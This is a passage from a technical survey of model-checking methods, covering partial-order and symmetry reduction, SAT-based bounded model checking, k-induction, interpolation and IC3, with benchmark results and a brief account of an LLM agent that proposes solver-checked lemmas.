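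If k of the n steps are visible, the same search visits n − k + 2^k states, so the saving disappears as k approaches n. In experiments cited in Peled's *Ten Years of Partial Order Reduction*, the reduction likewise fell rapidly as the number of visible actions grew. Peled also describes a partial remedy. If the property is "once p has happened, q always holds", then after p has happened the checker only needs to watch q, so actions that affect only p become invisible.

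Moving an invisible action earlier or later can change how many steps pass before a visible fact changes. Two runs that differ only in this way are stuttering equivalent. The reduction therefore preserves only properties that do not count steps. In linear temporal logic, these are the properties expressible without the "next" operator, such as the property that no reachable state is bad.

**C3: every cycle contains at least one state in which the search explores all enabled actions.** Suppose process P switches a private bit on and off endlessly, while process Q can take a step to a bad state. The other three conditions allow the search to explore only P's step in each state. After two steps, the search returns to a state it has already visited and stops without exploring Q's step. Antti Valmari first noticed this "ignoring problem".

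A depth-first search can easily detect a cycle, because the current path is on its stack. If an ample action leads back to a state on the stack, the checker explores all actions from the current state. Peled gives a weaker rule for safety properties, which requires only that at least one ample action lead to a state not on the stack.

A search with BDDs has no depth-first stack, because it handles whole sets of states at once. It can assume that any step back to a state found in an earlier round closes a cycle, but then it explores all actions in more states than necessary. Kurshan and colleagues instead used the fact that a cycle of the whole system must contain a cycle in the program of each process that moves. Before the search began, they marked at least one action on each of these local cycles, and they allowed a marked action only in states where the search explored all actions. This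 made the whole reduction a preprocessing step, so they could give the result to an unmodified BDD checker. On some designs that combined hardware and software, partial-order reduction and BDDs each ran out of memory alone, but the combination finished.

### Stubborn and persistent sets

Several researchers arrived at closely related methods. Valmari published stubborn sets in 1989, Patrice Godefroid and Pierre Wolper developed persistent sets soon afterwards, and Doron Peled introduced ample sets in 1993.

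A set of enabled actions is persistent in s if, as long as the system starts from s and takes only actions outside the set, none of those actions interacts with a member of the set. This is essentially C1. Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software*, explain that a search exploring only a persistent set at each state finds every deadlock, a state in which no process can move. If the state graph has no cycles, the search also finds every violated assertion within a process. An ample set is a persistent set that also meets the conditions on visibility and cycles needed to check more general properties.

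Stubborn sets are one way to compute persistent sets. The algorithm starts with one enabled action and adds every action that might interfere with it. If it adds a disabled action, it also adds the actions that could enable it. It continues until nothing is left to add, and the enabled actions in the result form a persistent set.

Sleep sets, a separate technique, record which actions the search has already tried from earlier states so that it does not repeat them in another order. Used alone, they reduce the number of transitions explored but not the number of states.

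The theory is subtle enough that a mistake in it went unnoticed for decades. In *The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*, Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2020) gave a counterexample to an early proof that stubborn sets preserve linear-time properties, and corrected the conditions that stubborn sets must meet. They found little effect on existing tools, because these compute cautious approximations that are still correct.

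### Finding the conflicts at run time

All these methods need to predict which data each process may use in future. The program text is often enough to predict this well for a protocol written in a small modelling language, but often not for ordinary C or Java programs with pointers and arrays.

In Flanagan and Godefroid's example, threads store messages in a shared hash table with 128 entries. Each thread inserts four messages and uses a formula to compute their positions. To know in advance whether two threads will use the same entry, an analysis would have to work out every message and every position. Static analysis instead assumes that any access may touch any entry, so it treats all the insertions as dependent, and the checker explores every order.

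Their solution, dynamic partial-order reduction, begins by running the program to the end in an arbitrary order while recording which thread accesses which data. Whenever a thread is about to take a step, the algorithm looks for the latest earlier step that conflicts with it and could have happened after it instead. If there is one, the algorithm marks the state just before that earlier step so that it can return there and try the other order. It continues until no marked states remain.

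Suppose one process performs x = 1 and then x = 2, while another performs y = 1 and then x = 3. There are six possible orders. If the first run lets the first process finish before the second starts, x = 3 conflicts with x = 2, so the algorithm goes back and tries x = 1, y = 1, x = 3, x = 2. In this run x = 3 also conflicts with x = 1, so the algorithm tries a third run, y = 1, x = 3, x = 1, x = 2. These three runs cover every order of the conflicting assignments, and the position of y = 1 makes no difference.

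With up to 11 threads, the hash-table program needed only one run, while the number of transitions under static reduction grew explosively. The limit of 11 comes from how the program numbers its messages. Thread t's m-th message is 11m + t, so 11 threads produce 44 different messages, and the hash function gives each its own entry. A twelfth thread's first message is 23, the same as the first thread's second message, so the two threads compete for an entry. In a second example, taken from a file system, one run was enough for up to 13 threads, because the fourteenth is the first to start with a disk block that another thread also tries to use.

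The reduction therefore depends on the conflicts that actually occur rather than on those a static analysis cannot rule out. But the algorithm assumes that the program always terminates, so its state graph has no cycles. It does not store visited states, and Flanagan and Godefroid saw no obvious way to combine it with a search that does. It can also do worse than static reduction, because it begins from an arbitrary step, while a good static analysis may find a smaller set that leaves that step out. A checker can combine the two by using the dynamic method to refine sets that a static analysis has computed.

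Programmers can also supply the information. Enea and coauthors (2026) describe "natural reductions", in which a programmer proposes points where all threads synchronise. The verifier can then check a simpler program with fewer orderings.

### Partial-order reduction for synchronous circuits

Burch and colleagues remarked that a synchronous circuit has no equivalent orders to skip. This is true of the steps within one clock cycle, but a circuit may receive the same requests in different cycles, and different sequences of requests can lead to the same state.

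Mann and Barrett illustrated this in *Partial Order Reduction for Deep Bug Finding in Synchronous Hardware* (2020) with a small circuit that has two inputs, each of which advances a pointer. The circuit has a bug that cannot appear before cycle 65. With four input combinations per cycle, there are 4^65 possible input sequences over 65 cycles, or about 10^39. Many of these differ only in when each pointer advances.

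A circuit can perform several actions in one cycle, so k actions give 2^k combinations. The first of their method's two stages checks whether the circuit can always reach the same state by performing each combination's actions one at a time over several cycles. If so, the checker forbids simultaneous actions, which leaves at most k + 1 choices per cycle, including doing nothing.

In the second stage, a solver tests whether pairs of actions are independent. It takes two copies of the circuit in the same unspecified state, applies the two actions in opposite orders, and searches for a case where the results differ. If no such case exists, and neither action can disable the other, the checker forbids one of the two orders. Some pairs commute only under a condition called a guard. For these pairs, the restriction applies only where the guard holds.

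Mann and Barrett's own tool took 1,437 seconds to find the bug with bounded model checking, which uses a solver to look for a violation within a fixed number of steps. With the reduction, it took 46 seconds, including the time for the checks. Most of the other tools and settings they tried did not find the bug within two hours.

They then tested circuits that move data packets through queues, with a deliberate bug in each circuit, using 49 combinations of data width and queue depth. The time limit was four hours. The average times below cover only the cases that both versions solved.

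| Circuit | Solved without reduction | Solved with reduction | Average time without (s) | Average time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial design 1 | 35 of 49 | 47 of 49 | 103.8 | 20.3 |
| Commercial design 2 | 25 of 49 | 34 of 49 | 470.8 | 4.9 |
| Queue with circular pointers | 35 of 49 | 47 of 49 | 230.3 | 18.9 |
| Queue built from a shift register | 25 of 49 | 33 of 49 | 912.6 | 5.6 |
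| Two to five queues with an arbiter (each) | 35 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 89–112 | 21–36 |

Forbidding simultaneous actions can make the shortest path to a bug longer. For the queue with circular pointers, it doubled the number of steps, but the search still became faster. Reordering without the first stage gave a negligible improvement.

These circuits suited the method because adding a packet to a queue and removing one usually commute, and the behaviour hardly depends on the data in the packets. Mann and Barrett still had to label the actions, state when each is enabled, and write one or two guards by hand after looking at failed checks. But their test for independence works directly on the transition relation, so it does not need a program text divided into processes.

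### Parts that are interchangeable

Symmetry reduction uses repetition among the parts of a system rather than among its runs. *Symmetry and Model Checking* (Emerson and Sistla, 1996) considers systems built from many identical processes. A permutation π renumbers the processes, and applying it to a state also renumbers any variable that holds a process number. Suppose process 1 is idle, process 2 is waiting, process 3 is using a shared resource, and a variable "turn" equals 1. Swapping processes 1 and 2 gives a state in which process 1 is waiting, process 2 is idle, "turn" equals 2, and process 3 is unchanged.

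The permutation is an automorphism of the system if it preserves the initial states and the transition relation:

T(s, s') holds exactly when T(π(s), π(s')) holds.

The automorphisms form a group, since composing two of them gives an automorphism and each has an inverse. The orbit of a state is the set of states that permutations in the group can map it to. The quotient is the abstraction that treats each orbit as a single state.

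Unlike the counter's low and high groups, orbits do not produce spurious counterexamples. Suppose state s in orbit A steps to t in orbit B, and let u be any other state in A. Some automorphism π maps s to u, so u has a transition to π(t), which is also in B. Every state in A can therefore step into B. Emerson and Sistla repeated this argument to prove that every path in the quotient corresponds to a real path from any state in its first orbit.

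The number of orbits can be very small. Ten identical processes with three local states each have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. If all ten are interchangeable, the only thing that distinguishes one orbit from another is how many processes are in each local state. The number of ways to divide ten processes among three local states is

(12 choose 2) = 66.

Twenty processes with three local states each have about 3.5 billion combinations of states but only 231 orbits under permutation of the processes. In general, n processes with m local states each have m^n combinations and (n + m − 1 choose m − 1) orbits. For a fixed m, the number of combinations grows exponentially in n, while the number of orbits grows polynomially.

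The reduction depends on how many permutations the system allows. If the ten processes form a ring and each communicates only with the next one, the automorphisms may be only the ten rotations. The 59,049 combinations then fall into 5,934 orbits, which is only about a tenfold reduction. A group of k permutations cannot reduce the number of states by more than a factor of k, since no orbit contains more than k states.

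### Why the property must be symmetric too

A quotient merges states that differ only in which process is which, so a checker cannot use it to verify properties of a particular process. Suppose a system has more than three processes, the property is "process 3 never uses the resource", and the checker represents each orbit by the state in which the highest-numbered process uses the resource. The search then never visits a state in which process 3 uses it, and the checker wrongly reports that the property holds.

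Emerson and Sistla therefore use only permutations that preserve both the transition relation and the property. All permutations of the ten processes preserve "no two processes use the resource at once". For a property about process 3, only those that leave process 3 in place can be used. The other nine processes are still interchangeable, so there are 3 × 55 = 165 orbits instead of 66. A property that names two processes gives 9 × 45 = 405 orbits. A long property that names every process may leave no symmetry, and Emerson and Sistla recommend splitting such properties into parts and checking each part separately.

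### Finding symmetries and representatives

Computing all the automorphisms of a state graph is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their node names. It would also require the full state graph. Emerson and Sistla avoided this by using the much smaller graph that shows which processes communicate with each other. They proved that if the processes are identical, every automorphism of this communication graph is also an automorphism of the system. Engineers usually know the graph's shape in advance, for example a ring or a star.

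Murphi, an explicit-state checker from David Dill's group at Stanford, lets the engineer declare symmetry in the model. Norris Ip and Dill added a data type called a scalarset, which is an unordered set of values. A model may copy such a value, test whether two are equal, use one as an array index, or apply a rule to all of them. It may not add to them, compare their sizes, or refer to a particular one. These restrictions prevent the model from treating one value differently from another, so every permutation of the values is an automorphism. Murphi can check the restrictions from the model's text before the search starts.

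However, some natural designs break the rules. In Mann and Barrett's queues with circular pointers, for example, each pointer is an index into memory, but the circuit adds 1 to it after every use, so it cannot be a scalarset. Similarly, a protocol that settles ties in favour of the lower-numbered process does not treat its processes alike.

To use the symmetries, the checker also has to recognise during the search when a new state belongs to an orbit it has already visited. It usually converts each state into a canonical representative, one fixed member of its orbit, and looks that up in the table of visited states. For ten processes that have only local states, sorting the local states produces this representative.

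Finding a canonical representative becomes hard when processes refer to one another. If the state also records, for every pair of processes, whether one is waiting for the other, each state contains a directed graph with the processes as nodes. Two states in which all local states are equal belong to the same orbit exactly when their graphs are isomorphic, so a fast general method for finding canonical representatives would also solve graph isomorphism. With ten processes, trying every permutation would take up to 3,628,800 attempts per state. A checker can use a faster rule that sometimes leaves several representatives of one orbit. The result is still correct, but the search visits more states.

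BDDs do not remove this difficulty. For a ring, a symbolic checker would need a BDD for the set of state pairs in which one state is a rotation of the other. McMillan showed that no variable order gives a small BDD for this kind of set.

### Measured reductions

The counting examples are ideal cases. *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Miller, Donaldson and Calder, reports that partial-order reduction changes exponential growth into polynomial growth for some real systems. For others, the reduced state space stays the same size as a parameter of the system grows. But the method saves nothing if every action depends on every other.

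In *Fighting State Space Explosion*, Pelánek examined how typical the large published savings were by collecting more than 100 papers on reducing explicit-state searches and grading their experiments. Most papers reported that their technique needed 10% to 50% of the original memory. Those that reported larger savings often had weak experiments, such as tests on a few toy models. Only about 40% of all the papers compared their technique with similar ones.

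Pelánek also ran several techniques in the public model checkers Spin, Murphi and DiVinE, on the models supplied with these tools and on some published case studies.

| Technique | Memory needed, compared with a full search | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order reduction | 5–90% | some models |
| Symmetry reduction | 8–50% | few models |
| Merging consecutive steps | 50–95% | similar models to partial-order reduction |
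| Ignoring variables whose values no longer matter | 10–90% | nearly all models |

No single technique reduced memory use on realistic models much below 5% of what the search needed without it. Simply ignoring unused variables did about as well as partial-order reduction, although far fewer papers had studied it. Pelánek attributed many of the more dramatic claims to simple models with unrealistically high parameters, and advised engineers to combine several simple techniques.

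These percentages probably understate what the methods can do on larger systems, because one can measure the ratio only when the full search also finishes. In the ideal symmetric example with three local states, the quotient has 37% of the states for three processes, 9% for five and 0.1% for ten. Pelánek's range for symmetry reduction is about what one would expect from systems with a few identical parts. The reduction can be exponential, but only if the model keeps the required structure as it grows.

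Partial-order reduction relies on actions that do not disable one another and satisfy α(β(s)) = β(α(s)), with few of them visible to the property. Symmetry reduction relies on a way of exchanging parts of the system that leaves the property, the initial states and T(s, s') unchanged. Both requirements must hold exactly, and the same would be true for a trained network. If one of ten processes has a slightly longer timeout than the rest, it is no longer interchangeable with them. Similarly, two actions that lead to almost the same state in either order are still dependent.

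## 1999–2026: searching with SAT solvers

During the 1990s several large hardware companies made BDD-based model checking part of their quality assurance. Memory limited the circuits they could check (Biere, 2003). *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) put the usual range of BDD-based checkers at hundreds of state variables. Finding a good variable order often took a long computation or manual work. SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula can be true, could already handle formulas with thousands of variables. Biere and colleagues therefore used a solver to search directly for a violation instead of computing the set of reachable states.

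A SAT solver takes a formula as a list of clauses that must all be true together. Each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A solver of the Davis–Putnam type gives one variable a value, works out which other values follow, and undoes the choice if some clause can no longer be true. It does not need a unique representation of the formula, so it stores little more than the clauses. It also chooses the next variable during the search, so the order can differ between branches, whereas a BDD has one order for the whole function.

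A circuit is easy to translate into clauses. If each gate's output gets an extra variable, the number of clauses grows linearly with the number of gates.

### Unrolling the transition relation

Bounded model checking (BMC) looks for a violation within k steps. It writes k copies of the transition relation in one formula, with a separate set of variables for each state along the run:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

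Here I(s₀) requires the run to start in an initial state. Any values that make the formula true describe a run that reaches a bad state, which is a counterexample. If no such values exist, there is no violation within k steps. The checker starts with k = 0 and raises it by one each time, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

Biere and colleagues introduced the method with a three-bit shift register. At each step the bits move one place to the left, and a design error puts a 1 into the empty place where there should be a 0:

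x'[0] = x[1], x'[1] = x[2], x'[2] = 1

Suppose the register starts at 000 and 111 is the bad state. With k = 1, the last state can be 111 only if x₀[1] = 1, but that bit starts at 0. With k = 2, the first bit of the last state comes from x₁[1], which comes from x₀[2], and that is also 0. With k = 3, the first bit comes from x₁[2] instead, which the error sets to 1. The solver finds the run 000, 001, 011, 111, so the shortest violation has three steps.

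The original example checked that a register is eventually empty. No finite run can violate this property, because the register might still become empty later. The formula therefore also requires a transition from the last state back to an earlier one, which makes the run infinite. State 111 leads to itself, so a run that repeats it forever is a counterexample.

### The 1999 experiments

Biere and colleagues chose designs on which BDDs were known to perform poorly. They compared two versions of the BDD-based checker SMV with two solvers, SATO and PROVE. The table gives the better result of each pair.

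| Design | BDDs | SAT solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplier, checked one output bit at a time | 8 of 16 bits in 2,202 s, then more than 1 GB | all 16 bits in 1,066 s, at most 5 MB |
| Barrel shifter | 6 registers in 509 s, more than 1 GB for 7 | 10 registers in 55 s, 11 MB |
| Mutual-exclusion circuit with a bug, 15 cells | 1,429 s, 702 MB | less than 1 s, 2 MB |
| Correct mutual-exclusion circuit | full proof for 8 cells in 19,595 s | 15 cells in 168 s, but only for counterexamples of length 10 |

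The difference in memory is the most consistent result. Speed depended heavily on the solver. The good results on the multiplier and the shifter came from PROVE, while SATO needed more than 22,000 seconds for the multiplier and failed to verify a shifter with nine registers in 21 hours. Multiplication was still difficult for PROVE. It avoided the exponentially large diagram that Bryant had proved unavoidable for BDDs, but it still had to search, and its time rose from 7 seconds for output bit 7 to 226 seconds for bit 14.

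The last row compares results of different strength. SMV proved that every request in the circuit eventually succeeds. The solver only ruled out counterexamples of one length, because Biere and colleagues had no bound on how long a counterexample could be.

### How far is far enough

If a bounded search finds no violation within k steps, longer runs may still contain one unless k is large enough to cover every reachable state. The diameter of a transition system is the smallest number d such that any state reachable from another can be reached from it in at most d steps. If BMC finds no violation up to k = d, the system is safe.

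The diameter can be very large even for a simple system. The 64-bit counter takes about 9 × 10^18 steps to reach its last new state, so a complete search would need a formula with that many copies of T.

Finding the diameter is also hard. Showing that d is large enough means proving that for every path of d + 1 steps there exists a path of at most d steps between the same two states. A SAT solver can decide whether there exist values that satisfy a formula, but not statements that combine "for every" with "there exists". These are quantified Boolean formulas, and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to decide them.

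They proposed replacing the diameter with the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. A SAT solver can test a proposed value by searching for a longer path without repetition. For the barrel shifter with ten registers, PROVE confirmed a value of 10 in one second, which turned the bounded search into a full proof. But the recurrence diameter can be far larger than the diameter. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, while the longest path without repetition passes through all the states.

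*Experimental Analysis of Different Techniques for Bounded Model Checking* (2003) likewise warns that the bound needed for a full proof may be too large for BMC to reach. Researchers therefore found several other ways to construct full proofs that still use a SAT solver.

### k-induction

The two checks for an inductive invariant, initiation and consecution, look at no more than one step. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck generalised them to k steps in 2000, in a method called k-induction. It has two parts:

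- **Base case:** no run from an initial state contains a bad state among its first k states. This is a BMC query.
- **Step:** no path consists of k good states followed by a bad one. The path may start anywhere, so this query leaves out I(s₀).

Any violation of the base case that the solver finds is a real counterexample. But a path that violates the step may start in an unreachable state, so the checker increases k and tries again. The step becomes easier to prove as k grows because it assumes more good states.

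On the three-bit counter with 7 as the bad state, the induction step for k = 1 is the consecution check that failed because 5 leads to 7. Increasing k alone does not help, because the counter can stay at 5 for any number of steps. The usual remedy is to require all states on the path to be different. The step then fails for k = 2 because of the path 3, 5, 7, and for k = 3 because of 1, 3, 5, 7. It succeeds for k = 4 because only 1 and 7 lead to 1, and both are already on the path.

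With n bits, the path through the unreachable odd states has 2^(n−1) − 1 good states, so k-induction needs k = 2^(n−1). The proof is no shorter than a complete bounded search, even though the invariant "the lowest bit is 0" is a single literal. k-induction works well when a few steps of history exclude the misleading unreachable states, or when someone supplies an invariant that excludes them.

### Bounded model checking of C programs

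Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda extended BMC to C programs with a tool called CBMC. CBMC replaces each loop with k copies of its body, gives a variable a new name at every assignment, and translates the result into a formula. It can also add an "unwinding assertion", which fails if a loop could run more than k times. If the solver finds neither a bug nor a failed unwinding assertion, the bounded search has covered the whole program.

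Many programs contain loops that run forever or for too many iterations to unroll. Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond k-induction*, give an example with an endless loop and a variable s that starts at 1 and never exceeds 5. The error requires s > 5, so the program is safe. But plain k-induction never reaches an answer, because the unwinding assertion always fails and the inductive step can always start from an unreachable state with s = 6.

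Automatically analysing each variable's range can supply the missing fact that s ≤ 5, and Gadelha and colleagues found that such ranges led to significantly more proofs. The researchers also used the failed steps to find bugs sooner. If a forward search from the start meets a path that leads to an error, the two paths together form a real counterexample, and each search covers only about half the distance.

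### Interpolation

In 2003 Ken McMillan found a way to obtain an invariant from a failed search for a bug. The method splits a BMC formula into two parts. Part A describes the first step, from a set of states Q that initially contains only the initial states. Part B describes the remaining steps and requires a bad state somewhere among them:

A = Q(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁)

B = T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

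If A and B cannot both be true, there is a formula J, called an interpolant, that uses only the variables of s₁, follows from A, and contradicts B. A program can compute J from the solver's proof that A ∧ B is unsatisfiable. J includes every successor of Q because it follows from A, and no state in J can reach a bad state within k − 1 steps because J contradicts B. J is therefore an approximate image of Q, which may contain unreachable states.

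Course slides from TU Graz (2024) present the procedure as a loop. The checker adds J to Q and repeats the query. If J adds no new states, Q is an inductive invariant and the system is safe. If A ∧ B is satisfiable while Q is still the initial set, the violation is real. If it becomes satisfiable after Q has grown, the violation may start from an unreachable state, so the checker increases k and restarts from the initial states.

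For the counter with k = 1, A allows s₁ to be 0 or 2, and B requires it to be 7. "The counter is even" is an interpolant, and the next round adds no new states, which completes the proof that the counter never reaches 7. "The counter is not at 7" is also an interpolant, but it includes 5, which leads to 7, so the checker has to increase k and start again. The solver's proof determines which interpolant the checker gets, and harder problems still need longer unrollings.

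### IC3: many small queries

Aaron Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) introduced IC3, an algorithm that never puts more than one copy of T in a query. IC3 is also called PDR, for property-directed reachability. Bradley compared its strategy to how a person proves a difficult theorem using many small lemmas. Each lemma is a clause, and the clauses eventually form an inductive invariant.

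IC3 keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Each later frame Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, and usually many unreachable ones. Each frame is a list of clauses, so adding a clause removes states from it. Every frame contains the one before it, and every step from Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁.

The algorithm repeats the following cycle, given as pseudocode in *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (Su, Ci and colleagues, 2025).

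**Blocking.** The solver looks for a bad state in the last frame Fₖ. If it finds a bad state c, IC3 checks whether c has a predecessor in the frame before:

Fₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬c ∧ T ∧ c'

Here c' means that the next state is c. If the formula is unsatisfiable, c is not reachable within k steps, and IC3 can exclude it from Fₖ and all earlier frames after F₀. If the solver finds a predecessor p, IC3 first tries to exclude p from frame k − 1, then the predecessors of p from frame k − 2, and so on. A chain that leads back to an initial state is a real counterexample.

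**Generalization.** IC3 tries to exclude many states at once, because excluding them one at a time would be no better than listing them. A single state is an "and" of literals, one for each variable. IC3 drops a literal, which doubles the number of states described, and uses the solver to check that the larger set contains no initial state and that no state in the previous frame but outside the set can reach it in one step. If both hold, IC3 leaves the literal out and tries the next one. The new clause is the negation of the "and" of the remaining literals.

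**Propagation.** When Fₖ contains no bad state, IC3 adds a frame. It then tests which clauses of each frame also hold one step later and copies those into the next frame.

The algorithm converges when two neighbouring frames Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁ become identical. Every step from Fᵢ then ends in Fᵢ. Since Fᵢ also contains the initial states and no bad state, it is an inductive invariant.

On the three-bit counter, F₀ is the state 0 and F₁ starts without clauses. The solver finds the bad state 7, which is b₂ ∧ b₁ ∧ b₀. The state 0 leads only to 0 and 2, so 7 has no predecessor in F₀. Dropping b₂ gives the set {3, 7}, and dropping b₁ as well gives all the odd states. Neither set has a predecessor in F₀. IC3 keeps b₀, because dropping it too would leave every state, including 0. The new clause is ¬b₀, which means the counter is even. This clause also holds one step later, so F₁ and F₂ become identical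 and the proof is complete.

With 64 bits, the algorithm works the same way and drops 63 literals. It needs about a hundred one-step queries, while k-induction and the step-by-step BDD search both have to follow a path through half of all the states.

However, the result depends on which literals IC3 tries to drop first. If it drops b₀ and then b₁, the set grows to {6, 7} and then to {4, 5, 6, 7}, which gives the clause "the counter is below 4". This is true after one step but not after two, so IC3 cannot propagate it. IC3 then adds more frames, finds 5 as a predecessor of 7 and 3 as a predecessor of 5, and learns that the counter is even only when it blocks 3.

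### Better generalization

Much of the research on IC3 since 2011 has concerned this choice. In the basic method, a single predecessor can prevent IC3 from dropping a literal, even if that predecessor is unreachable. An extension called CTG, short for "counterexample to generalization", tries to block that predecessor so that the literal can be dropped. Su and colleagues also tried to block the predecessor's own predecessors, up to a limit. This produces stronger clauses but takes many more queries, so they added a rule, DynAMic, that uses the query-heavy methods only for states that have proved hard to block.

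They tested each version on 536 problems from two hardware model checking competitions, with an hour for each problem.

| Generalization method | Problems solved, of 536 |
|---|---|
| Dropping literals only | 398 |
| CTG | 407 |
| Extended CTG | 415 |
| DynAMic | 432 |

The extended method on its own was slower than the simpler ones on most problems, but it solved more problems overall because better clauses helped on the hard ones. DynAMic solved still more by avoiding the extra work on easy problems.

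### What IC3 relies on

In a system with n variables, a clause with m literals excludes 2^(n−m) states. IC3 is efficient if a moderate number of short clauses make up an inductive invariant, regardless of how many states the system has or how long its runs are.

Some simple invariants have no short clauses. Suppose n bits start at 0 and each step flips any two of them, so the number of 1s is always even. Let the bad state be the one where only the first bit is 1. Every state with an odd number of 1s can reach the bad state, so the invariant has to exclude all of them. A clause that omits a variable would also exclude a reachable state, because flipping that variable makes an odd number of 1s even. Each clause therefore has n literals and excludes exactly one state, so the invariant needs 2^(n−1) clauses. For 20 bits that is 524,288 clauses, while a BDD for the same set has 39 decision nodes.

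If the circuit already contains a gate that computes whether the number of 1s is even, IC3 can treat that gate's output as an extra variable and replace all the long clauses with one literal. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with this option. On 840 competition problems, the option reduced the number solved from 606 to 564, because the extra variables make every query take more computation. But it also solved 12 problems that none of the tool's other settings could.

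IC3 needs facts that each involve few variables, but those variables can be anywhere in the circuit, so unlike a BDD, it does not depend on a good variable order.

### The state of the art in hardware

rIC3 is the strongest current hardware model checker by competition results. It took first place in two tracks of the HWMCC (2024), the Hardware Model Checking Competition. Its IC3 engine has only about 1,700 lines of code. Su and colleagues noticed that a typical IC3 query takes only milliseconds, so they wrote a solver for small queries that ignores the parts of the circuit a query does not involve. Replacing it with a standard solver, MiniSat, reduced the number of problems solved from 606 to 564. The best other IC3 engine in their comparison, that of nuXmv, solved 533.

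The competition version of rIC3 runs 16 threads at once, eleven with different settings of IC3, four with BMC and one with k-induction. The two older methods are therefore still used, BMC mainly to find bugs. rIC3 works on single bits and is relatively inefficient on arithmetic, which its developers attribute to losing information about whole numbers.

The 2025 competition is the latest with published results. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, 2025) removed every problem that all participants could solve within ten seconds. Each tool then had an hour for each remaining problem, on 16 cores.

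| Track | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single bits | rIC3 | 274 of 330 |
| Whole words | rIC3 | 267 of 330 |
| Whole words and arrays | Pono | 165 of 310 |

Of rIC3's 274 answers in the first track, 175 were proofs of safety and 99 were counterexamples. Arrays are harder because translating a memory into individual bits can produce an enormous circuit.

A counterexample counts in the competition only if a separate program can replay it. In 2025 only the single-bit safety track also required a certificate for each proof. The certificate is typically based on an inductive invariant, and a program can check it with a few solver queries. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues report in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that certification takes very little extra effort. The checks are also worthwhile, since they rejected 9 of 992 proofs and 23 of 833 counterexamples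 in the 2025 bit-level tracks.

### Learning how to generalize

The rules for choosing a generalization method are fixed in advance, although the best choice changes during a proof. *A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the choice during the run with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and gradually picks those that have worked well more often. The options are seven settings of the generalization step, from dropping literals to extensive blocking of predecessors. Before each choice, the algorithm receives a few measurements of the proof so far, such as the number of clauses in the current frame and the number of states waiting to be blocked. A setting gets a high reward if it produces a short clause that holds in later frames. Because "the counter is below 4" cannot be propagated, it would get a lower reward than "the counter is even".

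A-IC3 solved 653 of 914 competition problems within an hour each, compared with 603 for rIC3's standard method, 629 for CTG and 627 for DynAMic. Most of the gain over the standard method came from proofs of safety. CTG solved slightly more problems than DynAMic here, although DynAMic had solved 25 more than CTG in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different problems and different CTG settings, so differences of this size between fixed rules may not carry over to new designs.

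*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a larger role. Its agent, which runs on GPT-5.6-Sol, reads the circuit's source code, the property, and the states that IC3 is trying to block, then proposes lemmas in terms of whole registers. Solvers check every lemma before it enters a frame, so a wrong proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong proof.

In one of their examples, two copies of a controller pass through the phases idle, work and done, and must finish at the same time. IC3 has to block a state in which copy 1 is done and copy 2 is still working. Dropping literals gives the clause "copy 1 is not done", which is true after one step but false later. The agent instead proposes that both copies are always in the same phase, which is part of the final invariant. Stating that two n-bit registers are equal takes 2n clauses on single bits, but only one lemma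 on whole words.

Agentic-IC3 solved 10 of 14 problems, with an hour allowed for each. rIC3 and A-IC3 solved five each, all among those 10, and a conventional IC3 engine built on the same software as the agent solved none. Fan and colleagues had mostly picked problems that are hard for conventional IC3, so the result does not mean that the agent would win a competition. rIC3 solved the multiplier problem in 3 seconds, while the agent took 21. The agent spent 87% of its time on the ten solved problems waiting for the language model, so a faster model would speed it up considerably.

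All four failures were checks of processor designs. In one, the agent repeatedly confused values that belonged to different instructions, because its lemmas could refer only to the current state and not to earlier ones. Its successes depended on source code with named registers and explicit phases, which let a reader guess what the designer intended to keep equal. A trained network's weights have no such names or design intentions behind them, so an agent would have to guess useful lemmas from the network's behaviour.

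## 1997–2026: abstraction and refinement, from device drivers to neural policies

BDD-based checkers and SAT solvers search the complete transition system. Abstraction replaces it with a simpler system before the search begins, and a proof about the simpler system also holds for the original. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues noted in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) that engineers usually decided by hand which details to leave out, and that this took a good deal of insight.

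Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi proposed in 1997, defines an abstraction by a list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a given state. An abstract state records only which of the n predicates are true, so there are at most 2^n abstract states, even if the original system has infinitely many. There are often fewer, because some combinations are impossible. For example, x ≥ 5 cannot be true while x ≥ 3 is false. The single predicate "the counter is even" gives the two groups used earlier to prove the counter safe.

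### Refinement on a small program

The following loop resembles code in a device driver, the program that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware:

```
do {
    lock();
    old = packets;
    if (request) {
        unlock();
        packets = packets + 1;
        request = next_request();
    }
} while (packets != old);
unlock();
```

The program must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. Counterexample-guided refinement checks this in a loop:

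1. **Check the abstraction.** The first abstraction has one predicate, "the lock is held". It has no information about `request` or `packets`, so both conditions can go either way. The checker finds a path that takes the lock, skips the `if` block, goes round the loop and takes the lock again.
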